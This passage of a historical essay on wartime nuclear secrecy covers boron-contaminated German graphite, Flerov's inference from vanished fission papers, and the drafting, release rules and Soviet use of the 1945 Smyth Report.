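Fermi ran into the same problem with burnt graphite that month. His graphite came from the Speer company, and a physicist at a larger firm, National Carbon, had measured the boron in it. The ash captured less than half of what that measurement implied. Szilard guessed that boron was escaping with the fumes, but the National Carbon physicist thought this unlikely and did not want to pursue it. In February Szilard wrote that work on other moderators looked more promising. EPJ's *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program*, a summary of this research, says the tests dissuaded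 Fermi as well as Bothe. That seems too strong, since Szilard kept pestering the graphite companies, but the Americans came closer to giving up on graphite than the usual account suggests.

Some Germans also worked out what had gone wrong. Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found boron in the Siemens graphite in April 1941. In its February 1942 review of the whole project, the Army acknowledged that the sample had contained a little boron, but it still rejected graphite because it thought making anything purer was practically impossible. Bothe apparently never heard about Hanle's result directly. The Army shared reports only with those it thought needed them, so German compartmentalization may have done more than American self-censorship to keep him from learning about the boron.

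The Army's pessimism was reasonable, given what German industry could make. Park and colleagues recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data:

| Material | Neutron capture (millibarns) | Part due to impurities |
|---|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | none |
| National Carbon's purified graphite, United States, 1942 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| Speer graphite, United States, 1942 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| National Carbon's earlier graphite, United States | 5.5 | 2.3 |
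| Siemens graphite, Germany | 7.7 | 4.5 |

The impurities in the Siemens graphite captured five times as many neutrons as those in the graphite the Americans eventually used. American physicists solved the problem in the winter of 1941–42, when they learned of an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. They got the highest wartime priority for graphite, had the furnaces run hotter and longer, and even had the workers' clothes washed in boron-free soap. Fermi's reactor first ran on 2 December 1942.

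Germany lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was short of coke even for steel. In 1942 the German Army decided that uranium work would not produce results soon enough to affect the outcome of the war, and handed it to a civilian ministry.

If Fermi had published in the summer of 1940, the effect on Germany would probably have been small. His measured value of 3.0 would have supported Heisenberg's estimate against Bothe's, and Bothe might have looked for the missing boron several months before Hanle found it. But by February 1940 Heisenberg had come to doubt that even 3.0 was low enough, unless a better arrangement of the uranium helped. Publication also would not have supplied Germany with the coke.

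Other groups overlooked graphite independently of Bothe. The French team escaped to England in 1940 still committed to heavy water, and Weart reports that the British followed their lead. Soviet physicists did not seriously consider carbon at first. Weart takes this as a sign of how much difference Fermi's result could have made. It also suggests that heavy water was a sensible choice given what people knew. A German calculation of April 1940 had found it about ten times better than carbon at multiplying neutrons. If withholding the carbon figure misled anyone, it misled the British, who were fighting Germany, as well as the Germans.

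MIRI, summarizing Grace's study, concludes that Szilard's efforts overall probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. It adds that this may not have mattered much, because the Germans were far behind for unrelated reasons. Nobody in New York could know in 1940 that Germany would run short of coke, so withholding the figure was a reasonable precaution, even if it proved of little use.

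A working graphite reactor would not by itself have given Germany a bomb. In *The German Uranium Project*, Bethe (2000) argues from secretly recorded conversations that even in 1945 Heisenberg did not know how to calculate a bomb's critical mass, the amount of material it needs. Bethe thinks the Germans were trying to produce power.

### What Flerov noticed

The censors could hide results, but they could not hide that American physicists had stopped publishing them, and they made little effort to do so. During the war, TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences and its research council had announced "voluntary censorship" of all scientific publications. It also reported that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice because so little new research was free of secrecy.

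German physicists seem to have made little of this. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project*, a 2013 essay on Wellerstein's blog, looks at transcripts of conversations among German physicists whom the British interned after the war. Hahn recalled that papers his American collaborators sent him up to 1940 had shown their interest in the subject. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker recalled a letter from that year in which an acquaintance mentioned separating isotopes with General Electric. The papers and the letter arrived before the censorship took hold, and the essay concludes that the Germans had no really specific intelligence.

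The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov paid more attention to the fission papers that had stopped arriving. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, without being hit by a neutron. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, he joined the army, which trained him to service aircraft, but he kept following uranium research whenever he could.

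Articles on nuclear fission had appeared regularly in foreign journals before the war. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, Flerov noticed that they had disappeared and concluded that the work was now secret and that other countries were building an atomic bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to Kurchatov, to the government's science chief Sergei Kaftanov, and to Stalin.

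In the Linda Hall Library's account, the strongest version of the story, Flerov searched the journals in 1942 and found that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published anything on fission for two years. That is probably a little overstated, since Breit's committee let harmless papers through, but the dates roughly match because the committee started work around 1940.

Flerov and Petrzhak had reported their discovery in the *Physical Review* itself in 1940. According to Igor Golovin, Kurchatov's biographer, "the complete lack of any American response" helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were working on a bomb. Golovin's view is third-hand here, taken from the website of the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books, which quotes a book by the American weapons scientist Herbert York. The website describes the silence as deliberate but offers no evidence that anybody decided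 to ignore the Soviet paper. No such decision was necessary, because an American who wrote a follow-up would have had to send it through Breit.

Both cases are weak feasibility leaks. Flerov could infer from the missing papers that experts took a bomb seriously enough to hide their research, but not that a bomb would work.

Even that inference was riskier than it looks in hindsight. American journals stopped publishing fission research in the summer of 1940, when the United States had no bomb project, only some worried physicists and a committee that rarely met. Anyone who drew Flerov's conclusion that autumn would have been wrong about the Americans, though it was correct by 1942.

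How much a silence reveals depends on how likely it would be without a secret project. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader in Moscow thinks there is a 20 percent chance of an American bomb project, and that fission papers would disappear from the journals 95 percent of the time if there were one. If they would otherwise disappear only 5 percent of the time, noticing the gap should raise the estimate to about 83 percent. If the war and the physicists' own caution would make them disappear half the time anyway, the estimate should rise only to about 32 percent. A gap in a single subject is therefore much more revealing than a general shortage of papers. Breit created the more revealing kind of gap by putting fission under special review while the United States was still at peace, though wartime censorship of everything else later made it less noticeable.

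### Flerov's letters and the spies' reports

The best evidence that Flerov's letters mattered comes from Kaftanov, who received one of them and recalled them as one of the essential factors in the Soviet decision to start a program. But he published his recollections in 1985, more than forty years later, and in 2000 the weapons scientist German Goncharov complained in an article that distorted versions of the letters had appeared in print.

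Russians have also had reasons to prefer one version or the other. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) describes a bitter dispute in Russia over how much credit for the bomb belonged to scientists and how much to spies. He says the argument was about whether Russian science had made a real contribution or the country was condemned to borrow and steal from the West. The story of a lone lieutenant deducing the American secret from journals favors the scientists' side.

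Papers published before the censorship began prompted a Soviet proposal for military work on atomic energy months before Flerov could infer anything from the silence that followed. In February 1941, Maslov urged the government to organize this work in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941). He based his case on recent papers, most of them published abroad, which pointed to a chain reaction in uranium-235 or in uranium enriched with it.

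Spies could supply evidence that foreign governments were acting, which neither the papers nor their absence could provide. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that shortly after the German invasion, Soviet intelligence learned of large British and American efforts to develop a fission weapon. Soviet leaders had assumed until then that nobody could build one in the foreseeable future, and these reports made them take more interest in their own nuclear scientists.

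Some of the intelligence was little better than gossip. According to an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, a physicist at Columbia mentioned to a friend, a doctor, that the chemist Harold Urey was about to visit London to discuss an enormously powerful explosive. The doctor, a communist, reported it. Moscow's officers in New York had no idea what it meant but passed it on, and John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in Britain, confirmed that Urey was coming. Szilard had asked Urey in 1940 to set up a committee to control publication. Breit's scheme, which could stop a paper at the journal, could not prevent leaks through conversation.

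The spies' reports probably influenced Soviet officials much more than Flerov's letters did. They came from several sources, described actual programs, and began reaching Moscow in 1941, whereas Flerov could offer only an inference. His letters may still have helped persuade officials who didn't understand the reports about uranium, because a physicist with no access to those reports was telling them the same thing. But the Soviet Union would very likely have pursued a bomb even if American physicists had kept publishing harmless papers about fission.

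On 28 September 1942 Stalin approved a resolution to resume work on uranium, and the following February the government set up a laboratory under Kurchatov. Kurchatov later wrote to Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief, to complain that the work still had far too little support. According to the Wilson Center's note on that letter, the scientists and the intelligence reports had both prodded Stalin to act, but the resulting program was small.

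## How the Smyth Report separated public facts from secrets

By 1945 the Army had already taken over from the physicists' committee. About 500,000 people had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the bomb, and Groves expected all of them to keep quiet. Yet on 12 August, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima and three days after Nagasaki, the War Department published a roughly 200-page history of the project. In *The Smyth Report*, an essay on how the document came about, Wellerstein (2017) says he knows of no other case in which the history of a secret weapon appeared within days of its first use.

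### Two reasons to publish

In the preface to the *Smyth Report*, Smyth (1945) justified disclosure on democratic grounds, arguing that citizens are ultimately responsible for their country's policy and "can discharge such responsibilities wisely only if they are informed". He did not expect the average citizen to understand how an atomic bomb works, so he wrote for the engineers and scientists who could understand it and explain it to everyone else.

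Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the project from Washington, wanted a history for much the same reason. In a memorandum that the Department of Energy quotes, they asked for a fairly detailed account that included all the essential science and credited individual scientists.

Groves explained in the foreword that the book contained all the scientific information the government could safely release, and that anyone who disclosed or obtained more without permission was "subject to severe penalties under the Espionage Act". Former workers could talk about anything in the book, but had to assume that everything else was still secret.

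He wanted this boundary because he did not think so many people would keep completely silent after the war. Without it, each person would have to guess what was harmless, and a fact stays secret only if everybody who knows it guesses cautiously. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people know a fact and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of deciding it is harmless and repeating it in public. The fact then has only about a 37 percent chance of staying secret. If a clear official line cuts each person's chance of repeating it to one in ten thousand, that rises to about 90 percent.

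Groves had also learned that releasing a little can be safer than releasing nothing. Earlier in the war he had tried to stop local newspapers from printing anything about Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State. According to Wellerstein, he found that reporters dug up a lot on their own if they were told nothing, but tended to file their story and move on if they were given even a very limited one.

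In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth found it curious that both those who wanted to release as much as possible and those who wanted to release as little as possible had supported an extensive official account. They agreed on publishing but not on how much to publish. Smyth wanted to help experts explain the bomb to others, which set no natural limit on what to release, since almost any fact might help. Groves needed only a clear line between public and secret facts, with enough made public that people would accept the line.

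### From commission to publication

Smyth chaired the physics department at Princeton and consulted for the project's laboratory in Chicago. In the fall of 1943, he discussed the idea of a public report with Conant and with Arthur Compton, who ran the laboratory. He recalled that he was asked in March 1944 to write it. Groves sent him a formal letter in April, and the project's governing committee approved the plan in May.

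To write the history, Smyth had to be exempt from compartmentalization, the rule that each worker learns only what the job requires. The heads of the project's main sites learned by letter that he needed "rather complete information" about their work. He wrote in an office at Princeton with barred windows, a large safe blocking the door to the hallway, and an armed guard in the next room day and night.

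The original plan was to write a very complete draft and cut the secrets later. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes letters in which Smyth described his progress to Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory. Smyth had criticized the choice of site for the laboratory because he wanted the draft to record that people had held this opinion, though he fully expected the censors to delete the remark. But by February 1945 he had begun to censor himself, leaving nearly all the numerical constants out of the Los Alamos chapter because they would add little for readers and might force him to revise the whole thing before publication.

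Oppenheimer disliked the chapter. He sent detailed corrections in April, nearly all of them about material that the censors removed anyway.

Groves and Conant thought the drafts were too technical, spent too long on Los Alamos and named too few people. After Smyth revised them, Groves passed the manuscript to his scientific adviser, Richard Tolman. Tolman and two physicists on his staff edited and censored it, and Smyth recalled that Tolman checked every paragraph against the written orders on what it could include. They finished in July.

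Couriers then took copies to selected project leaders, who had to return them with a written opinion. Some had only a few hours to read the report, and many just signed a statement that they were satisfied. But Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who commanded the Manhattan District, sent a detailed review. He was concerned about how the report divided the credit, and he wanted it to state that the Army had no responsibility for the text beyond requesting it. Groves did not add the statement. Reviewers with so little time could catch obvious blunders, but the report's security depended mostly on Tolman.

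Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, still had to be persuaded. In his diary for 1 August, reprinted in Ptak (2008), he admitted that the draft was too long for him to read and that he was very doubtful about publishing anything. He saw the report as a way to counter "reckless statements by independent scientists" after the bomb was used. He wrote that everyone in the room would have preferred no report if the government could have prevented those statements. But Groves had concluded that a careful official statement was "the lesser evil", and this influenced Stimson strongly because he considered Groves a very conservative man.

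On 2 August they discussed the report for two hours in Stimson's office. Groves and Conant tried to reassure Stimson that it would not give the Soviet Union anything vital. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, also attended because Britain was a partner and had to consent. He had not read the manuscript and could not understand why the Americans wanted to publish such a report. He became quite alarmed when he read it.

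Groves and Conant met Chadwick again and changed his mind. He wrote in a letter that the project was so unusual in its nature and organization that publishing such an account might be needed "to maintain security of the really essential facts". Wellerstein says that the British relented under pressure, so the letter may make Chadwick sound more enthusiastic than he was. Still, he gave Groves's reason for publishing rather than Smyth's. He accepted publication as a way to protect secrets, and only for a project as unusual as this one.

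On 9 August, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, President Truman made the final decision to release the report. Bush recalled in his memoirs that Truman listened to both sides, looked up at the ceiling and said, "I regret that I have to make decisions such ..." then paused before giving the order.

Truman gave a blunter reason in his own note, transcribed by the Truman Library (1945). He ordered a release for Sunday because "so many fake scientists were telling crazy tales about it". He dated the note 10 August, but it mentions an event from later that week, so he must have written at least part of it afterwards. He may have been thinking of a *New York Times* story of 8 August, in which a scientist who had been connected with the project claimed that Hiroshima would stay radioactive for seventy years. The claim was wrong, and it was the sort of statement that Stimson had worried about a week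 earlier.

Groves already had a thousand copies locked in his office. The covers lacked the intended title, *Atomic Bombs*, because he thought it too revealing to print in advance. Somebody was supposed to rubber-stamp it on at the last moment, but in the rush almost no copies were stamped, so the long subtitle became the title. The War Department gave the copies to the press for use on the radio from 9 p.m. on 11 August and in the next day's newspapers.

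### The release rules

Groves sent Smyth the rules in writing on 21 May 1945, though the two men had been working with unwritten versions since at least early April. Wellerstein calls them the first declassification rules for the bomb. They consist of three conditions, and an item could meet each of them in either of two ways:

- The item is worth telling. Either it is important for a reasonable understanding of the project as a whole, or it is of real scientific interest and likely to be a real help to scientists in the United States.
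- The item is already within reach. Either competent scientists generally know it, or they could deduce or guess it from what they know, once they also know that the project as a whole succeeded.
- The item would give a rival little help. Either it has no real bearing on making atomic bombs, or a group of 15 competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

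The original wording joins the first two conditions with "and" and the last two with "or", so it is unclear how they combine. The most sensible reading is that an item had to be worth telling and also either within reach or of little help to a rival.

The contents of the report support this. Smyth gave two chapters to administrative history, though no outsider could have deduced who ran which laboratory or which committee approved what. That material qualified only because it had no real bearing on making bombs, so an item cannot have needed to meet all three conditions. Another possible reading, that the rules let in anything of little help to a rival whether or not it was worth telling, would only have let Smyth add trivia. Wellerstein also treats the last two conditions as alternatives.

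An item needed to pass only one of two security tests. Most of the difficult judgments were about what scientists could deduce and what a small group could discover.

When the censors judged what scientists could deduce for themselves, they took into account that Hiroshima had shown a bomb was feasible. In 1940 a physicist could have listed several ways to separate uranium-235 without knowing whether any would work on an industrial scale. After Hiroshima, the same physicist would know that the Americans had somehow got enough material for a bomb, and could work out what else had to be true. The censors treated everything that followed from this as already public.

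The weak point of this test is the word "guess", because a scientist could guess that the Americans had used any of the methods on the list but could not tell which ones had worked. The Smyth Report has one chapter on each of two methods of separating uranium and two chapters on plutonium. Official confirmation would be much more useful than a list of good guesses to a government deciding where to spend its money, but the rules as written in May did not distinguish between the two.

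On or shortly before 31 July, somebody who had apparently seen this problem changed "can be deduced" to "will surely be deduced". Wellerstein considers the change very slight, but the new wording is a good deal stricter, since somebody could eventually deduce most things. The change probably had little effect on the text, which Tolman had just finished editing, but it may have helped to reassure Stimson, who went over the rules the next day.

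The test of what a small group could discover is a way to estimate how long secrecy would delay a rival. Fifteen people working for a year is a tiny effort compared with the Manhattan Project, so hiding something they could find out would delay a serious rival by a year at most. The carbon measurement that Pegram asked Fermi to keep secret in 1940 would have passed the test easily, because Fermi had made it with one student.

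But the same measurement shows a problem with the test. Bothe and Jensen were competent scientists with a good laboratory, and they still got the wrong answer for carbon. Publishing a result spares a rival the risk of such a mistake as well as the work, but the test was based only on the work.

The test also applied to each item separately. If the report contained forty facts that would each have taken such a group a year to find, a rival would have needed 600 person-years to find them all. A large country could have supplied that much labor, but it is not negligible, and a censor reviewing a manuscript one paragraph at a time has no obvious point at which to notice the total.

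### Applying the rules

The table applies the rules to four kinds of material. This report has no record of Tolman's reasoning on each paragraph, so the middle columns are a reconstruction from the rules and Smyth's letters.

| Material | Already within reach? | Little help to a rival? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic fission physics | Yes, mostly in print by 1940 | Often, since small groups could repeat the measurements | Released |
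| Approaches to assembling the weapon | No, in the censors' opinion | No | Withheld, apart from a general statement of the problem |
| Plutonium metallurgy | No | No, because a college laboratory could not get the materials | Withheld |
| Names of participants | No | Yes, since a name does not help anyone build a bomb | Added |

Fission physics was the easiest case because, as Smyth pointed out in 1962, scientists everywhere knew the basic principles before the American project began.

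Plutonium was closer to the line between public facts and secrets. American physicists had kept it out of the journals since 1940, but the Berkeley letter on neptunium had already revealed the first step in making it, and a physicist who knew that the bomb worked could reasonably have guessed the next step. The Smyth Report, released in August 1945, named plutonium in two chapter titles.

The censors were much stricter about weapon assembly. Smyth told Oppenheimer in April 1945 that he could describe the general problem but would have to leave out every approach to solving it. The published chapter on Los Alamos covers the most basic design issues and says very little about work there after April 1943. It does not mention implosion, the assembly method that had taken up much of the laboratory's effort since then.

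Some physicists at the University of Pennsylvania soon tested this decision by accident. According to a letter in the Princeton Alumni Weekly from the child of one of them, they had worked on radar and sonar during the war but not on the bomb, and held seminars to work out the physics behind the Smyth Report. They turned their notes into a book and submitted it for publication in 1946, but security concerns delayed it until 1948. Officials did not formally censor the book, but they persuaded the group to drop its discussion of the method that Smyth had left out.

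This was a small group of competent university scientists, much like the one in Groves's rule, and it had reached one of the project's most sensitive subjects within about a year. It had the Smyth Report to start from, and discussing a method is much easier than making it work. But if outsiders could reach the idea itself, the rules allowed Smyth to mention it in 1945. The officials who asked for the cut were evidently applying a stricter standard than the written one.

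Smyth had the most trouble with plutonium metallurgy. Groves wanted it left out of the report, along with much of the chemistry, because the average scientist would find the work extremely difficult without supplies he could not get. Smyth told Oppenheimer that he was "not entirely clear how this criterion should be applied". He thought it probably meant cutting plutonium metallurgy and at least some of the chemistry. He planned to write a new version and go through it with Groves and Conant.

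He had reason to be confused. If scientists cannot use a piece of information because they lack the materials, one could just as well argue that it is safe to publish. Groves had in mind a rival who would one day have the materials and would then need the results that nobody could get without them. The written rules of May made this clearer by using what a group could discover in a college laboratory as a test. Smyth and Tolman still had to decide who was competent, which laboratory was well equipped and what had a "real" bearing on the bomb.

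Groves had Smyth add more names to the report for security reasons. He feared that scientists and contractors who felt overlooked would reveal secrets while trying to claim credit after the war. Credit had been a problem for secrecy from the start, for both Joliot in 1939 and Breit's committee in 1940.

The other rules worked against this plan, because being named was little reward for a chemist whose work had been censored. The people whose work was most secret got the least recognition. Hanford, which used about a fifth of the project's resources, received two paragraphs. Wellerstein, drawing on a dissertation by the historian Rebecca Press Schwartz, reports that chemists and metallurgists sent Smyth angry letters for years. He thinks security only partly explains the imbalance, since physicists ran much of the project and naturally saw the bomb as an achievement of physics. At Los Alamos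 in August 1944, the physics divisions had about 20 percent of the staff, compared with 22 percent for chemistry and 28 percent for engineering and ordnance.

### A line that only insiders could see

Smyth admits in his preface that he left out many interesting developments for reasons of secrecy, but the text does not show where the omissions are. Wellerstein's example is the chapter on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating uranium isotopes by passing a gas through barriers. The chapter has enough principles and simple calculations to look thorough to an untrained reader, but it contains nothing about how the barriers were made and only hints at the severe corrosion that the engineers had to overcome.

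This suited Groves very well. People who had worked on the barriers could see at once that the book left them out, and so knew not to discuss them. Flerov had noticed when American journals stopped printing papers on fission, because he knew what they used to print, but outsiders reading the Smyth Report had no earlier version to compare it with.

The line did not stay fixed for long. Truman ordered that nothing more be released, and Groves was at first happy to comply because he expected Congress to soon pass a law that would make secrecy someone else's responsibility. By the end of October he could see that Congress would not act soon. Scientists were asking for more freedom to publish, and contractors wanted the Army to declassify reports on their wartime work.

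In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to draft a proper declassification policy with a committee that included Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Urey, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports* from OSTI, the Energy Department's office for scientific information. The members were not convinced that hiding scientific information could contribute to national security for long, but they accepted that some of it would stay classified. They sorted the project's work, subject by subject, into material to release at once, material whose release would benefit the country and its long-term security, and material to keep secret. The first formal guides followed in March 1946. By the end of that year the reviewers had declassified about 500 documents, which many scientists outside the project dismissed as insignificant.

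## What the Soviet Union and the American public learned from the Smyth Report

A Russian translation of the Smyth Report was already typeset when Groves asked Tolman for a proper declassification policy in November 1945. It came out in Moscow on 30 January 1946 in about 30,000 copies. LinguaHiroshima, a catalogue of books about the atomic bombings, lists the state railway press as the publisher.

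The writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn recalled having a copy of the Smyth Report for two nights in a labor camp, and later giving a talk on it to about ten fellow prisoners in a Moscow jail. One of them, the biologist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, had been locked up for a year and knew nothing about the bomb, but he could fill in some of what Solzhenitsyn had forgotten. Historians treat Solzhenitsyn's stories with some caution. If this one is true, it illustrates Groves's rule that the report could include whatever competent scientists could work out for themselves.

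The Smyth Report's most important readers were working on the Soviet bomb. Stalin had turned a small laboratory effort into a crash program after Hiroshima. By 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, counting miners and construction workers, according to the historian David Holloway (*David Holloway’s Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). Many of them had to learn an industry that had not existed a few years earlier.

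The essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin on how the Soviets used the Smyth Report. It served them as a general guide to separating isotopes, a checklist of problems to solve, and "a primer in nuclear engineering" for thousands of engineers and workers. When the Soviets ran into an obstacle, they sometimes checked the report again to see how the Americans had dealt with it.

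### The deleted sentence

A running reactor accumulates fragments of split uranium, and some of these absorb neutrons that the chain reaction needs. Engineers call this poisoning. The first printing of the Smyth Report included a sentence explaining that an unforeseen poisoning effect had very nearly kept the Hanford reactors from operating. Groves had considered this a borderline secret while Smyth was writing. He allowed it at first, then changed his mind and removed the sentence from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September.

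The Russian translators claimed to have worked mainly from the Princeton edition, and small details in their text support this. But their translation includes, word for word, the deleted sentence that is missing from that edition.

The American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed this when he reviewed the translation in 1948. He concluded that at least one technically trained person in the Soviet Union had studied the report in great detail. He thought the Soviets had probably also noticed the other passages that Americans had hoped they would overlook, and that the information about Hanford was certainly compromised.

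People usually tell this as a story about how trying to hide something draws attention to it. That is plausible here, since most of the other changes between the editions were cosmetic, such as printing first names instead of initials, and a missing technical sentence would have stood out. Strictly speaking, though, the restored sentence shows only that the translators compared editions. They could also have found it in the British government's edition of 1945, where nobody had removed it. The US Government Printing Office was still reprinting it in 1947. (The deletion was therefore never likely to protect much, whatever the translators made of it.)

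The sentence was a useful warning, because a designer who knew about Hanford's trouble could look for the effect before building a reactor. But it did not identify xenon as the cause or include any measure of how strongly xenon absorbs neutrons. In 1962, Smyth still listed the xenon effect among the major secrets his report had kept. He was right about the measurement, but he seems to have forgotten that the first printing revealed that the problem existed.

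### What the book added to the spies' reports

Soviet intelligence already had far more sensitive material than anything in the book. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, had separately told Moscow that the simplest way of assembling a bomb would not work with plutonium, and that a plutonium bomb would need implosion, which Smyth had left out entirely. Since the first Soviet bomb was to use plutonium, this was probably the most valuable information the spies supplied. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* puts the total taken from the Manhattan Project at about 10,000 pages of technical material, including plant designs for Oak Ridge, the uranium separation site in Tennessee.

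Gordin argued in a talk published by the Carnegie Council (2010) that the Smyth Report was useful to the Soviet Union even though it was censored and spies had already supplied secret documents. The stolen documents were kept secret in the Soviet Union too. Beria and Kurchatov showed them only to the heads of very large laboratories and their deputies, who had to sign a promise not to spread them. When the extent of the spying became known in the late 1980s, many Soviet physicists were shocked, because they had assumed that the stories of espionage were American propaganda.

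The documents were also haphazard and often out of date, and according to Gordin none of them showed how big the factories had to be. Beria worried that they might be disinformation, so he had everything checked repeatedly, partly by setting up parallel laboratories. By contrast, an ordinary engineer could read the Smyth Report and learn roughly which plants the project needed and in what order the processes came.

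Soviet spies and the Smyth Report mostly informed different people. A few leaders learned from the spies what the report had left out, while thousands of engineers got from the report an outline that Beria could hardly have given them from stolen papers without exposing his sources. Each source probably also made the other easier to believe, since the Soviet government had less reason to suspect an account published by its rival when its own spies had sent home documents that agreed with it.

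Historians disagree about how much the spying mattered. Gordin thinks it mattered less than people suppose, and that the Soviets would probably have built a bomb not much later without it. In *Роль разведки в создании первых образцов советского ядерного оружия*, a Russian-language article on the role of intelligence in the first Soviet nuclear weapons, Zhang argues that foreign experience was no less essential than state support and the scientists' own work, and that the Soviets learned of it mainly from intelligence reports. In *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race*, a 2011 symposium on Gordin's work by Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, the historian Barton Bernstein writes that it is still unclear how much the Smyth Report sped up the Soviet bomb, because so much about the Soviet project remains secret.

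The shortage of uranium suggests that the gain was modest. Gordin calls uranium the bottleneck of the whole Soviet project, and Holloway says that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get uranium for it. A Soviet team searching Germany that year found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. The Soviets did not find the large deposits in the part of Germany they occupied until 1946.

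The Smyth Report did not help the Soviets find uranium ore. Any time it saved their engineers would have brought forward the first test, in August 1949, only to the extent that engineering was delaying the project. The report seems more likely to have saved the Soviets months than years, but this is a guess.

### Was it a breach of security?

Szilard, who had spent 1939 and 1940 trying to keep fission results out of print, objected that the report "clearly indicates the road along which any other nations will have to ...", according to Schweber and colleagues. In 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the new Atomic Energy Commission, called the report's publication "a serious breach of security". Dwight Eisenhower, then president-elect, complained in late 1952 that the report contained too much information, including the exact locations of the production plants.

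Eisenhower's example was poor, because Truman's announcement of 6 August 1945 had already named Oak Ridge and Richland, the town next to Hanford, and nobody could have hidden factories of that size for long in peacetime. The president also ordered the release, so "breach" is an odd word for it. But Szilard's objection was serious, because the book confirmed which ways of making bomb material had worked.

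Bertrand Goldschmidt, a pioneer of the French nuclear program, thought the book was invaluable to a country starting out because the most important thing in a wide field of research was to learn beforehand which approaches "can or cannot lead to success", even from the basic principles alone. The Soviets may have saved less this way than his argument suggests, since Holloway says that, like the Americans, they pursued every path at once. Still, Stalin chose to follow the American route as closely as possible because he thought it was the fastest and most reliable.

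Groves defended the report as an essential source of accurate information for a country eager for news. He was not worried about the outline it gave because he thought the hard part was engineering, and in December 1945 he told an audience in Washington that a foreign bomb was a problem for their grandchildren. He eventually settled on an estimate of 20 years for a foreign bomb.

Gordin points out that Groves had another reason for this number, which was classified. He had cornered 97 percent of the world's known uranium. If he believed the Soviets would have hardly any ore, he had reason to worry less about what they could read. But that figure left out deposits not yet known, which turned out to matter, and the Soviets tested a bomb after four years. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes Gordin's verdict on the dispute, that Groves's critics were "more right than wrong".

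Smyth wrote in 1962 that the discovery of the spies had removed any doubt he had about publishing. This is a weak defense of the decision, because in 1945 American officials knew that some information had leaked, but not how much or what, so they could not have based the decision on the leaks. The spies' reports also didn't reach most of the people who used the book.

He also argued that the United States never released any official information on the hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union still built one very quickly. But by then the Soviet Union had a nuclear industry and experienced designers, and Fuchs had passed on some of the American work on hydrogen bombs. This example shows that secrecy can fail, but not that publication is harmless.

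Smyth was more convincing about how publication had benefited the country. In 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission after a long public argument, and he found it difficult to see how that argument could have taken place with less information. Goldschmidt also thought publication was wise on balance, despite what he had said about its value to other countries. He thought total silence would have left the public hungry for information and led to worse leaks, which was Groves's own reason for publishing.

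The critics were probably right that the report helped the Soviets and that Groves undervalued the outline he was giving away. Whether publishing it was a mistake depends on how one weighs delaying the Soviet bomb by perhaps some months against having an informed debate in Congress and preventing leaks, as the report may have done. In 1962 Smyth wrote that even a delay of a year or two no longer seemed very important, though it might have seemed more important in 1949.

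### A bomb made by physicists

The Smyth Report was an unlikely best-seller. McGraw-Hill found the manuscript dull and rather technical and suggested a rewrite, but Smyth refused because he would have had to take it through the censors again. Princeton University Press published it as it stood. It was on the *New York Times* best-seller list from October 1945 until January 1946, and Princeton eventually sold nearly 127,000 copies. About 8,000 of these went to people at Oak Ridge through the employees' welfare organization. Because their work had been compartmentalized, it must have been the first full account many of them had read of what they had been making.

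Smyth had written the report for engineers and scientists, but other people read it too. The publisher had a paragraph in the first chapter reworded because so many readers wrote in to say that "photon", which was correct, was a misprint for "proton".

American readers came away seeing the bomb as a triumph of physics. In her 2008 dissertation, the historian Rebecca Press Schwartz traced this view to the Smyth Report. She thought the report favored physics because of both Smyth's own interests and the security rules. She argued that later histories and popular books followed Smyth's emphasis, so a security decision made in 1945 still shaped how people understood the project decades later.

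The thesis is persuasive, but the book was not the only influence on the public's picture of the bomb. On the day of Hiroshima, Stimson credited the bomb largely to Oppenheimer's "genius", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *General Groves invented the atomic bomb not Oppenheimer* (2026), and the Army had hired a *New York Times* reporter to write articles that other newspapers could copy. Continued secrecy also made the picture hard to correct. Wellerstein notes that some of the chemistry for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel stayed classified until the 1960s.

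Wellerstein also thinks the physicists had a point. Every science contributed to the bomb, as it did to the B-29 that carried it, but fission made the bomb different from other weapons.

In April 2017 the historian Jimena Canales argued in *The Atlantic* that officials had played down the chemistry in the report so that the public would not associate the bomb with the poison gas of the First World War. Smyth and Conant had both worked on chemical warfare during that war, and some of the project's scientists in Chicago had warned that people might compare the bomb to prohibited weapons.

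Wellerstein rejected this in a reply the next month. Many drafts of the report and much correspondence about it survive, and he had seen nothing in them to connect the omissions with a fear of that comparison. The dates don't fit either. Smyth's text was final by 31 July, and officials worried about the comparison later, when Japanese accounts of radiation sickness reached the American press in late August. Before Hiroshima, they had expected blast and fire to kill anybody close enough to get a dangerous dose of radiation.

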